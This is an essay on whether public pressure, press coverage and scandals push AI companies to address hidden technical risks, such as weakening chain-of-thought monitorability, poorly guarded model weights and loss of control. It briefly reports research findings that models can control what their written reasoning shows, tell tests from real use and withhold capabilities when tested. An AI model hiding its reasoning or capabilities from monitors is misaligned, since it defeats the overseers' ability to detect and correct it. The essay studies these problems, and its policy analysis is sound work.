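# Does Public Pressure Track Technical AI Risks That Are Hard to See?

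## What public pressure is and what it would mean for it to track a hidden risk

Public pressure on a company is the harm it expects from losing customers, bad publicity or public anger. Even without a law, a company that fears for its sales or reputation may change what it does. How far public pressure extends to risks from artificial intelligence (AI) is an open question. Users notice when a chatbot is rude or wrong, but they cannot notice a danger that is too technical for them to follow, that is inside the company, or that will not do harm for years. These hard-to-see, or hidden, risks include some of the worst outcomes that AI researchers worry about.

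The answer matters because so much AI safety work is voluntary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found that companies still manage AI risks largely by choice. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that describe how a developer plans to handle risks as its models grow more capable. The European Union, South Korea and California had begun to write some of these practices into law. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a November study of the world's largest companies, still describes most instruments for governing AI as voluntary.

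Where the law does not compel companies to act, people tend to expect that concern for reputation will. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) give "ensuring public confidence in AI" as one reason for red-teaming, or attacking one's own model to find its faults. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, lists corporate reputation among the arguments that can motivate such work, and reports that many practitioners persuade their leadership by pointing to long-term benefits for the firm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the link itself when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company warned its models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, with "safety incidents, regulatory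 intervention, or reputational harm" as possible results. These are all statements of expectation, and a firm that fears for its reputation can still spend its effort on whatever its critics are talking about.

### Who presses, and with what

Customers put pressure on a company by leaving, or by asking for something before they sign a contract. Voters may never use the product, as with people who oppose a data centre near their homes, but the company can still fear their anger, and that fear counts as public pressure. Once a legislature responds to the anger by passing a statute with fines, the company is answering to the law, which is a different force even if the same people prompted it.

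Staff are in a different position because they can know the hidden fact. They can argue inside the firm, refuse work or resign, and a resignation sometimes makes the matter public. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher quit with a warning that the leading labs were gambling with people's lives. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* recounts how the fear became general news that week. Semafor's business desk was soon wondering how lawyers would word the danger in the share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Within days, staff pressure had become public pressure and then a question for investors.

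Investors care about a danger insofar as it costs the firm money. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company's filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The filing also lists the chief executive's reputation as a risk. But Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that it has little about risks to anyone other than investors, which is roughly what one should expect of a document written for people buying shares.

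Courts work more slowly and usually require an injured party. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a voluntary promise can become industry best practice, which can then support a negligence suit. Bengio and colleagues are less sure that existing liability law fits. An injured person may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build on it and the users.

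If a company repairs a flaw after its engineers protest, a court rules against it, and newspapers criticize it, the repair is poor evidence that public pressure works, because the engineers or the court may have prompted it.

### Three ways a risk can be hard to see

Some risks are hard to see because they are technical. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers monitor this text, often using a second AI model, to catch a model planning something it should not do. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of these properties are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's earlier *Will it become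 harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight could degrade.

OpenAI's own researchers expect the same. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) measures how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how far it can control what its written reasoning shows. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Customers would not notice this. If anything, they would see a better product, because a model that predicts text better is generally more capable, so they may end up favoring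 models that are harder to oversee.

Other risks are hard to see because they are internal to the company. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Bengio and colleagues observe that when a developer releases weights openly, users can remove the safeguards more easily and nobody can recall the model. The same would apply to stolen weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on the commitments they made in 2023. The average score was 52% across all commitments but 17% for the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scoring relied on what companies had disclosed, so a company could score zero because its security was weak or because it had not disclosed strong security. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, so they do not know which companies to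 punish.

Delay can also make a risk hard to see. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this. The evidence since then is somewhat more worrying. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cites recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, as proof that AI agents do not always behave as their developers intend. But a full loss of control has not yet happened, so reporters have no victims to interview.

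These categories overlap, since a loss of control would probably begin as a technical fault inside a company. Distinguishing them still helps because the remedies differ. An on-site inspector can check how a firm guards its model weights today, but can only estimate what a future model will do.

Visible harms draw more public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examined what people typed into search engines in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several years of prominent warnings from scientists. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that young people had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, a harm any parent can easily picture. Search counts measure curiosity, though, and don't show whether a company changed its product.

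Customers can also judge the day-to-day reliability of AI products fairly well, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), because reviewers publish their findings and tests for invented facts are widely available. Companies seem to know which harms the public will hold against them. An investor document described by Gizmodo warned that the chatbot Grok's capacity to produce nonconsensual or exploitative images might bring "user or advertiser backlash".

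### From hidden fact to repair

For public pressure to fix a hidden problem, someone must first detect it, then the press must report it, the public must react, the company must expect a loss, and engineers must make a repair. Weakly guarded model weights can illustrate these steps.

The flaw is hard to detect because most of the people who could find it work for the company. Bengio and colleagues describe developers who hold test results and safety findings that outsiders never see, and who use models internally that are stronger than any on sale. Independent scientists cannot build their own copy to study, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the developer can miss a dangerous capability, because models are increasingly able to tell a test from real use and may not show the capability in testing. If the flaw is in how the weights are protected, the people likely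 to discover it are a security engineer, a hired auditor or a thief.

If the engineer talks to a reporter, the reporter still needs to understand the flaw, confirm it and persuade an editor that readers will care about the permissions on a file server. If no theft has happened, there is no event to report, and the story competes with stories about events that have happened.

Readers may then agree that the matter is serious but not cancel a subscription or change their vote, because the issue lacks salience, meaning prominence in their minds compared with other issues. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Yet when they surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, respondents placed AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem.

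The company must also expect the anger to cost it more than the repair would. Bengio and colleagues note that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that customers see the reputation of a firm or a whole industry more readily than the quality of one product, so a careless firm can benefit from its competitors' caution. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider, which controls the weights and chains of thought, may spend too little because others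 collect part of the value that its spending creates.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, however, reports several studies in which teams put more into responsible AI once customers showed a concrete interest. Work on explainability, or showing how a system reaches its outputs, gained support inside firms when managers could see that customers wanted it. Explainability is technical, so customers can influence work on at least some technical problems. But those customers knew what to ask for, and few would think to ask who can copy a model's weights.

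The last step is repair, which is possible only if a fix exists. A file server can be given better locks. For other problems, Bengio and colleagues describe gaps in the science: researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and nobody can yet give firm, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a given harmful behaviour. A company under pressure to fix something it cannot fix, or would rather not pay to fix, can still turn to impression management, which means improving how it looks without repairing what people criticised. The same industry review describes organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word "safety-washing" and notes that companies keep their voluntary commitments unevenly.

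Each added step makes the chain less likely to succeed. If each of the five steps succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed about one time in six. In practice, the steps are not independent. A spectacular accident can carry a problem through detection, coverage and public anger in a single day. A company can also skip the middle of the chain by quietly fixing a flaw because it fears future press coverage. This anticipatory pressure does not appear in the news, so a lack of coverage does not prove a lack of pressure. But it depends on the company believing that somebody would eventually find the flaw, and that belief may be weak when the flaw is well hidden.

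### Four tests of tracking

Public pressure could be strong, frequent and even useful without following hidden risks at all. To say that it tracks a risk is to make a stricter claim, with four parts:

1. **Aim.** People press about this risk, and not about a neighbouring one that is easier to picture. Outrage over a chatbot's conversation with a child fails this test as far as weight security is concerned, however justified it is.
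2. **Size.** The pressure grows as the danger grows and is heavier for larger dangers than for smaller ones.
3. **Duration.** The pressure lasts as long as the repair takes. Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which public interest leaps up and then fades with the problem mostly unsolved, describes a failure on this point.
4. **Real repair.** The company removes or reduces the danger itself. A new policy page, a donation or a reshuffled committee does not count unless the danger shrinks as a result.

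Few kinds of evidence bear on all four. A count of news stories can show what the press targeted and for how long, but not what engineers did next. A study of a boycott may show that a firm lost sales or made concessions without showing whether the concessions fixed anything. Surveys record what people say they would do.

Whether public pressure matches the size of a risk is especially hard to test for AI. For an older hazard, a researcher can compare the amount of press coverage with the number of deaths. The hidden risks of AI have no agreed count to use in that comparison, and Bengio and colleagues list the severity and prevalence of emerging risks among the things researchers still do not know how to measure. Any test therefore has to rely partly on evidence from other industries, and it is uncertain how well that evidence applies to AI.

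Real fixes are even harder to verify. *Unmitigated?* relies on companies' public disclosures because outsiders cannot directly see their internal risk practices. To check whether a company has properly secured its weights after a scandal, an outsider needs much the same access that would have exposed the weak security before it.

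## Theories of why public attention rises and fades

Public anger often fades before anyone has fixed the problem that caused it. The best-known explanation comes from the economist Anthony Downs, whose *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) argued that Americans rarely stay focused on one domestic problem for long, even a crucial and continuing one. Writing about pollution, he noticed that attitudes to the environment had changed much faster than the environment itself. He concluded that a public sense of crisis has less to do with real conditions than with a regular cycle of rising interest followed by boredom. If he is right, public pressure will tend to fail both the size test and the duration test, because interest depends more on this cycle than on how serious the problem is.

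### Downs's five stages

The cycle starts with a pre-problem stage, when a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not paying attention. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than after the public takes an interest, and Downs gives racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. The next stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", which often follows dramatic events such as the riots of 1965 to 1967. People are frightened but confident of a quick solution, partly because American voters expect their leaders to say that every problem has one.

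In the third stage, people realise that a solution would take a lot of money and some sacrifice by large groups. The problem often turns out to be a by-product of something millions of people enjoy. Cars, for example, cause smog, but people keep buying them. In the fourth stage, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and push it out of their minds, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarmed discovery, with the advantage of being new.

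The post-problem stage is a long limbo with occasional revivals of interest. The government may have set up agencies and programmes during the alarm, and Downs thought these almost always persist. He therefore expected a problem that had been through the cycle to receive more attention and effort, on average, than one the public had never discovered.

Hidden AI risks look like pre-problem issues, because specialists are worried and few other people are following. Downs remarked that conditions are worst before the public notices, but the reverse may be true for AI. Models are becoming more capable and, according to evidence from the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's researchers, harder to monitor. The public could go through alarm, discouragement and boredom while the danger is still small, and have lost interest by the time it is large.

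### Do hidden AI risks meet his conditions?

Downs did not think every problem goes through the cycle. He listed three characteristics that such problems generally have to some degree.

One condition in Downs's account is that the people who suffer from a problem are a minority, usually under 15% of the population, so most people do not suffer enough to keep their attention on it. This fits hidden AI risks poorly. If thieves copy a model's weights and do nothing with them for a year, nobody suffers that year, however serious the theft, while nearly everybody might suffer in a full loss of control. Neither case resembles unemployment, which millions of people live with every day. Downs's reasoning still applies, and with more force, because people who have a problem can organise and testify about it long after everyone else is bored, and a hidden AI risk has no such people until it is too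 late for them to help.

Another characteristic is that the arrangements causing the harm also benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Chain-of-thought monitoring fits this well, since users benefit from the same training that can weaken it. Weight security fits less well, because customers gain nothing from weak security, although the company saves some money and spares its engineers some inconvenience. Downs allowed that technology can solve some problems with no sacrifice except money, and weight security may be one of them. If the public loses interest in it, the cause will probably be boredom rather than dismay at the cost.

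His last characteristic is that the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is. Public interest in the causes of riots fell sharply when television stopped showing riots every night. Films about rogue machines have been popular for decades, but their excitement comes from an imagined outcome. Current problems appear as a badly set file permission or a statistic about how legible a model's reasoning is. Even the imagined outcome may not hold people's attention, given how few searched for "AI extinction" during years of warnings.

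The theory therefore fits hidden AI risks in part, but it describes problems that have victims. Without victims or a dramatic event, the cycle may never start, which would be worse than attention fading.

### People depend on the news for what they cannot see

Whether the public starts paying attention to an issue depends heavily on the press. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the first empirical study of agenda-setting, the effect of news coverage on which issues people think are important. During the 1968 presidential election, they had asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the most important issues of the day. McCombs reports in a later overview, *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, that the answers closely matched the previous month's news. More than 300 studies have followed. Many compare the ranking of issues in the news with the public's ranking,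 and the vast majority of these find a correlation of +0.50 or higher, where +1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

A correlation cannot show who influences whom, because editors also respond to their readers' interests. McCombs answers that the evidence includes surveys that follow the same people over time and laboratory experiments in which researchers chose what people watched.

Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, argued that the news has more influence on opinion when an issue is less "obtrusive", meaning that people have less direct experience of it, and when it has been prominent for less time. The cost of living is obtrusive because shoppers see prices for themselves. According to *Issue-Specific Agenda-Setting*, by Winter, Eyal and Rogers, Zucker found an effect for pollution, drug abuse and energy, but none for the cost of living, unemployment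 or crime.

Winter and his co-authors then compared front pages of the Toronto Star with Canadian opinion polls. Concern about national unity, which at the time mainly affected Quebec, correlated strongly with front-page coverage two to five months earlier. Concern about inflation correlated with the most recent month's coverage but had no steady relationship with earlier coverage. They had only four polls, so these results are no more than suggestive.

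Hidden AI risks are about as unobtrusive as an issue can be. Someone who reads nothing about chain-of-thought monitoring will not encounter it in daily life. Public concern can therefore follow the size of such a risk only if coverage does, because people can't use their own experience to correct for newspapers that exaggerate or ignore the risk. On Zucker's account, the press should also have most influence while an issue is new, which makes the first stories about a hidden risk unusually important.

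However, coverage alone does not make people consider an issue important. McCombs describes a "need for orientation", which is high when a person finds a topic relevant and is unsure about it. In one set of results he reports, the correlation between the issues newspapers emphasized and the issues people considered important was +0.68 among those with a high need and +0.29 among those with a low one. For television, the figures were +0.55 and +0.05. Most people are unsure about hidden AI risks, but many may think the risks irrelevant to their own lives, and those people will barely react to the news. Americans were largely unmoved by saturation coverage of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal because, on McCombs's reading, they did not think the scandal relevant to how Clinton governed.

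Agenda-setting also affects which parts of a subject people consider important. McCombs cites a correlation of +0.78 between Japanese newspapers' coverage of eight aspects of global environmental problems and Tokyo residents' views on them. The same process could leave a country very concerned about AI but hardly aware of model weights, if most stories are about jobs and chatbots. A poll showing that AI as a whole has become more salient is therefore weak evidence that public pressure is aimed at a hidden risk.

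### Room for only a few problems

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treat public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for. Each public arena, such as a newspaper or a legislature, has a finite "carrying capacity", and a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place. Attention in one arena also draws attention in others, as when a hearing produces news stories that lead to another hearing. This helps explain why attention can grow so fast once it starts.

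Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, describe the resulting hierarchy in three levels. A few problems reach celebrity status. A larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep attention on them. Most stay on the margins of public attention.

Downs argues that the public tires of a problem, largely because of what the solution would cost, while Hilgartner and Bosk argue that a problem can lose attention simply because something more dramatic turned up. If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, a company that secures its model weights poorly might escape pressure because of a war or a more dramatic story about AI.

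The middle level is probably the realistic goal for a hidden AI risk. Specialists who keep raising a problem can inform large business customers, staff and legislators without a mass audience, and have a proposal ready in case the wider public takes an interest. But they cannot threaten a company with a mass loss of customers, so the pressure they apply is steady but weak.

### Quiet politics, and what a scandal can do to it

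The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way when few people are watching. He studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. These rules affect who controls large employers, but voters seldom follow them, so political parties gain little by taking them up. Managers generally got the rules they wanted, which Culpepper attributed more to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to their expertise than to campaign donations. When the public starts paying attention to an issue, politicians have to worry about how voters will react, and the managers' advantage shrinks.

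AI seems well suited to quiet politics, because a legislator who wants to understand how models are monitored needs somebody to explain it, and many of the people best able to do so work for the companies concerned. Culpepper's theory is about who writes the rules, not why customers leave, but it matters here because if companies can shape the rules unobserved, there will be no strong law to make up for weak public pressure.

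Culpepper and Taeku Lee describe how this can break down in *Billionaire Backlash* (2026). Lee explained the argument to Grossmann (2026) in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*. It rests on "latent opinion", the political scientist V. O. Key's term for views that people hold but that ordinary polls and interest groups do not bring out. Many voters already distrust large companies but have no good way to act on that distrust. A scandal gives everyone the same story at the same time, reduces a complicated subject to a simple one and makes people angry. Policy entrepreneurs, as Culpepper and Lee call them, still have to turn that anger into rules. The two have also run survey experiments, some through Oxford's Banklash project, on how stories about corporate wrongdoing affect support for regulation.

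Their best case for a hidden technical problem is Goldman Sachs. In April 2010, Republicans were blocking the Dodd-Frank financial regulation bill in the US Senate. Senator Carl Levin had subpoenaed Goldman's emails. Culpepper says the bank handed over two million, expecting nobody to read them all, but Levin's staff did. At an 11-hour hearing, Levin read out messages in which employees disparaged deals the bank was selling to its clients. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) recounts that the blockade collapsed almost overnight and the bill was law within three months. Most viewers could not have explained the securities, but they could understand a banker calling his own product rubbish. However, Levin had the legal power to demand the emails, and the financial crisis had already happened.

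Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 are a closer parallel to a hidden AI risk, because there had been no crash and users had noticed nothing. At the start of that June, the European Union's privacy bill, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was in trouble, with more than 3,000 amendments, many of them from Silicon Valley. Snowden then revealed how American intelligence was getting at data held by technology companies. The following March, the European Parliament passed the bill with ten votes against. The outrage was mainly about government spying, but it helped a bill on how organisations handle personal data because that bill was already under consideration. Public anger about one problem can apparently help address a related one if someone has already drafted legislation.

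Other scandals have had no effect on policy. American climate policy did not change after reporters revealed in 2015 that Exxon's scientists had accurately modelled global warming decades earlier. Culpepper and Lee explain this by distinguishing "hard" issues, which people know they need to think about, from "easy" ones, on which they already have a gut reaction, often a partisan one. By 2015 climate change was an easy issue for Americans. A scandal works when it turns a hard issue into an easy one and gives everyone the same gut reaction.

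Americans split along party lines over the 2022 collapse of the exchange FTX, even though cryptocurrency is hard to understand. In survey figures reported by Prospect, 31% of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14% of Republicans. Hidden AI risks are also hard to understand, which should make a partisan split less likely but may not prevent one.

Culpepper expects AI to follow the successful pattern. He told Grossmann that majorities of voters on the left and the right want more regulation and that politicians are ignoring them. A large enough scandal, he predicts, will therefore bring "big AI regulation". He thinks the trigger could be an AI system going wrong in defence, or a financial crisis over companies' spending on data centres. These two events would probably produce very different laws. Investors' losses would naturally lead to rules about accounts and lending, which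 would not address model weights unless someone had already drafted a clause to include.

There are reasons to discount the prediction. Prospect objects that the book's most compelling examples are at least ten years old, and that partisan media may since have destroyed the shared reaction the theory depends on. Lee concedes that the average effect across all corporate scandals might be small and not very positive. The book describes what scandals can do in favourable conditions but doesn't estimate how often they do it.

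### Accidents that reveal a danger

Other scholars put more weight on events than on wrongdoing. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined focusing events: sudden, fairly rare events that do harm, or suggest greater harm to come, and that officials and the public learn about at nearly the same time. This leaves people who want to keep a problem quiet little time to contain it. The classic case is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil pollution law, and it passed one the year after the spill. Birkland also found that an event matters more when organised groups are ready to use it, as environmental groups were with oil spills. There was no comparable lobby for hurricanes.

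A hidden AI risk can become visible this way if, for example, thieves publish stolen weights or an AI agent does something alarming outside a test. An event can draw attention even if it is weak evidence of the risk. Climate scientists had been warning about global warming for years when the heat and drought of 1988 made it a national story in the United States, although one hot summer proves little about a long trend. A gradual loss of the ability to monitor models is harder to dramatise because it doesn't happen on a particular date.

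The theory of social amplification of risk, proposed by Roger Kasperson and colleagues in 1988, tries to explain why small events can cause large reactions. Information about a hazard passes through scientists, reporters, officials and neighbours, each of whom can strengthen or weaken the message. The reaction can then have effects beyond the original harm, such as lost sales for a whole industry. People react strongly when they take a minor accident as a sign that experts do not understand a technology. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths but did lasting damage to nuclear power in America.

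This is encouraging for hidden AI risks, since an AI company might face heavy pressure after a near miss, before anyone has died. But under the same theory, a warning gets weaker each time a reporter finds the topic too technical or a manager calls a finding preliminary. Roger and Jeanne Kasperson later wrote *Hidden Hazards* (1991) about serious dangers that societies overlook. The theory gives no way to predict whether concern about a particular risk will grow or fade.

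### What remains after attention has gone

The hopeful theories depend on speed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose public pressure on a company halves every month after a scandal. After six months 1/64 of it remains, and after a year 1/4,096. The total pressure from the scandal equals about 1.44 months at full strength (1/ln 2). If the company needs a year to rebuild the way it guards its weights, it will do most of that work under very little pressure.

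Suppose that in the first weeks someone sets up a regular inspection that exerts one-eighth of the outcry's initial pressure but does not fade. Within about three months, the inspection exerts more pressure than the outcry. Over a year it supplies the equivalent of 1.5 months of full-strength pressure, slightly more than the outcry did. Real attention falls less smoothly than this and sometimes revives, and a company may commit itself early by hiring a team or signing a contract. But if attention fades anything like this fast, a slow repair depends on a rule or institution that somebody created near the start.

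Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that Downs never made clear whether people realise the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If they realise it before, the alarm may fade without producing any lasting change, but if the government has already acted, the agencies it created will remain after interest falls.

Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 creations, replacements and closures of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. This activity peaked at the same time as public concern or just afterwards. In the policy areas they cite, it was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, although their table shows no such rise for housing. As they acknowledge, a government can reorganise without changing any policy, so the count measures activity, not success.

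A new institution can also end public attention. *Why Do Issues Whose Time Has Come Stick Around?*, a study of gun control, notes that interest often collapses once policymakers have made a superficial response. Voters can see whether shootings continue, but not whether a new AI safety office has ever looked at a company's access controls, so an office that does little could satisfy them for a long time.

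Even effective institutions can later be weakened or abolished. Downs cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency at the centre of the War on Poverty, as an institution that had survived, but Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished the replacement in 1981. In 2018, Congress exempted a group of mid-sized banks from some of Dodd-Frank's requirements, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

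Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who campaigned for privacy law in California, tried to prevent this. Legislators passed a version of his proposal in 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, and technology companies began trying to weaken it. In 2020 he put a tougher law to a public vote, with a clause allowing amendments to strengthen it but not weaken it. About 56% of voters approved it. According to Culpepper, the companies then went to Virginia, where a legislator introduced a milder privacy bill that Amazon had written.

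## How a firm divides its effort between visible and hidden safety work

Even when public attention lasts, a company decides which safety work to do in response. It can spend a month making its chatbot more careful with teenagers, which parents and reporters will notice, or a month tightening access to its model weights, which they will not. Two bodies of economic theory bear on this choice, one about products whose quality buyers cannot judge and the other about employees whose bosses can measure only part of their work.

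### Paying for what nobody sees

Shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them, and they learn about a wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third kind of good, the credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. The usual example is repair work, where a mechanic who both diagnoses and fixes a car can sell an unnecessary repair without the owner ever knowing. Competition does not eliminate this fraud, and Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, found that competing repairers in their formal model never reach a stable state without some of it.

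*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) points out that economists also use the term when buyers know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it. The car owner does not know what repair he needs but can tell whether the car runs, while someone buying tuna from a dolphin-friendly fishery cannot taste whether the fishery kept its promise. Hidden AI safety is more like the tuna, because a business customer may sincerely want a model whose weights are well guarded, but the chatbot answers questions equally well whether or not they are.

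Suppose customers would pay an extra $5 a month for good weight security. A careless company can make the same promise as a careful one. If customers believe both, the careless company collects the $5 without doing the work, and if they believe neither, the careful company earns nothing extra. So customers can care a great deal about safety and still give no company a reason to supply it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, compared AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate either. They also noted that bad brakes can injure pedestrians, who did not buy the car. Even perfectly informed customers might therefore ask for too little safety, because part of the harm falls on other people.

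The usual remedies need something the buyer can check. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts from the old advice to have the mechanic leave the replaced part in the trunk, so that the customer can at least see that he replaced it. A warranty or a liability rule instead makes the seller answer for a product that fails. A company can't show customers its access controls the way a mechanic can show a replaced part, and a liability rule can't apply until the weights have been stolen and somebody can show it.

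Dulleck and colleagues tested whether reputation could fill this gap. Their 936 participants played buyers and sellers in a laboratory market where only the seller knew whether the buyer needed the expensive product or the cheap one. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to how well the market worked. Competition lowered prices, but sellers still often supplied inadequate products unless a liability rule stopped them, and that rule had by far the clearest effect. Earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, found that reputation does help when buyers can judge quality after the purchase, as they can with wine.

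Buyers in the laboratory market had one advantage over buyers of AI, because they found out whether their purchase had worked. But each buyer knew only his own history with a seller, and there was no press. The experiment gives reason to doubt that repeat business protects hidden quality, but it is much weaker evidence about what a newspaper investigation would do.

### A teacher with two jobs

Customers judge some of an AI company's safety work, and the rewards for that part can affect the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why, using a dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach to the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a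 statewide test to improve her rating.

A stripped-down version of their model puts an AI company in the teacher's place. The company chooses an amount of visible safety work, v, and an amount of hidden safety work, h. Each unit of visible work earns it *a* in reputation and each unit of hidden work earns it *b*. Usually *b* is smaller, because outsiders seldom learn of hidden work. The company's gain is

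a·v + b·h − ½(v² + h²) − g·v·h

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of either kind of work costs more than the last. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds interact. Doing more of one makes the other more expensive if g is positive and cheaper if g is negative.

The company adds work of each kind until one more unit would cost exactly what it earns:

a = v + g·h  
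b = h + g·v

The first line gives v = a − g·h. Putting that into the second and collecting the terms in h gives

h = (b − g·a) / (1 − g²)

and, by the same steps, v = (a − g·b) / (1 − g²). Public anger about visible problems, *a*, therefore appears in the formula for hidden work, and the sign of g decides whether it helps or hurts. The table shows what happens when *a* rises from 4 to 6 while *b* stays at 3.

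| How the two kinds of work interact | a | Visible work, v | Hidden work, h | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (g = 0.5) | 4 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |
| | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| They are independent (g = 0) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| They help each other (g = −0.5) | 4 | 7.33 | 6.67 | 14 |
| | 6 | 10 | 8 | 18 |

When the two kinds of work compete, more pressure on visible safety reduces hidden safety work to zero. This happens because visible work has become the better use of the same people, even though *b* has not fallen and nobody at the company has to be cynical. Total safety work rises from 4.67 to 6, so an outsider who counted safety staff or safety spending would conclude that public pressure was working. When the two kinds help each other, the same pressure raises hidden work from 6.67 to 8, although the public never asked for any.

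### Shared budgets and shared tools

A positive g is easy to imagine in a company with a fixed safety budget. A scandal breaks over a chatbot's conversations with children, and the executives want a fix within weeks. They borrow engineers from the team that was restricting access to the model weights and take computing time that another team had booked to study whether the company can still monitor its models' reasoning. Both projects are delayed by three months, and customers don't notice the delay.

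g can be negative only if the two kinds of safety work share tools or skills. Suppose the same company responds by building a system that runs a model through thousands of simulated conversations and flags the alarming ones. Adapting that system to look for a model that misleads its overseers takes much less work than building a new one. Tighter logging, introduced to investigate complaints, might also help catch an employee copying files.

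Both stories are plausible, and both could be true of the same company at once. I expect g to be higher for chatbot manners and weight security, which have little in common except the budget, than for testing for bad advice and testing for deception, which have a lot in common.

In the month after a scandal, a company has a fixed number of engineers, so almost any work it adds takes their time away from other work. Over two years it can hire more engineers, which eases this tradeoff. A brief outcry may therefore harm hidden safety work more than a long campaign would.

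Finding out which case holds would require data on a company's spending on hidden work before and after a burst of bad publicity, which AI companies do not publish. Factories' toxic emissions are better to study, because regulators count some releases that the public never sees. Existing models of AI companies do not answer the question. Tsoy imagines a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations, and which will pay the model's provider for safer training. This is a sensible account of *a*, but Tsoy treats safety as one quantity that more training data improves, so the provider never has to choose between kinds of safety.

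### Raising the reward for hidden work

An intermediary, such as an auditor or a specialist reporter, can turn a hidden fact into one that outsiders can use. In the model this raises *b*, which can be read as the reward a company would get if outsiders knew about its hidden work, multiplied by the chance that they find out. With a reward of 6 and a chance of one half, *b* is 3. If an auditor raises the chance to three quarters, *b* becomes 4.5. In the competing case with *a* at 6, hidden work then rises from 0 to 2, and visible work falls from 6 to 5.

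The formula also shows that, to keep hidden work steady, an intermediary must raise *b* by *g* for every unit that *a* rises. Where the two kinds of work compete strongly, a large scandal about something else can easily reduce hidden work by more than a modest audit increases it.

An auditor who checks paperwork creates a different problem. If a company earns a good rating by having a written security policy, writing policies becomes another visible task, and the locks on the file server don't improve. The teacher's problem then recurs within the audit itself, and this applies equally to the groups that rate AI companies.

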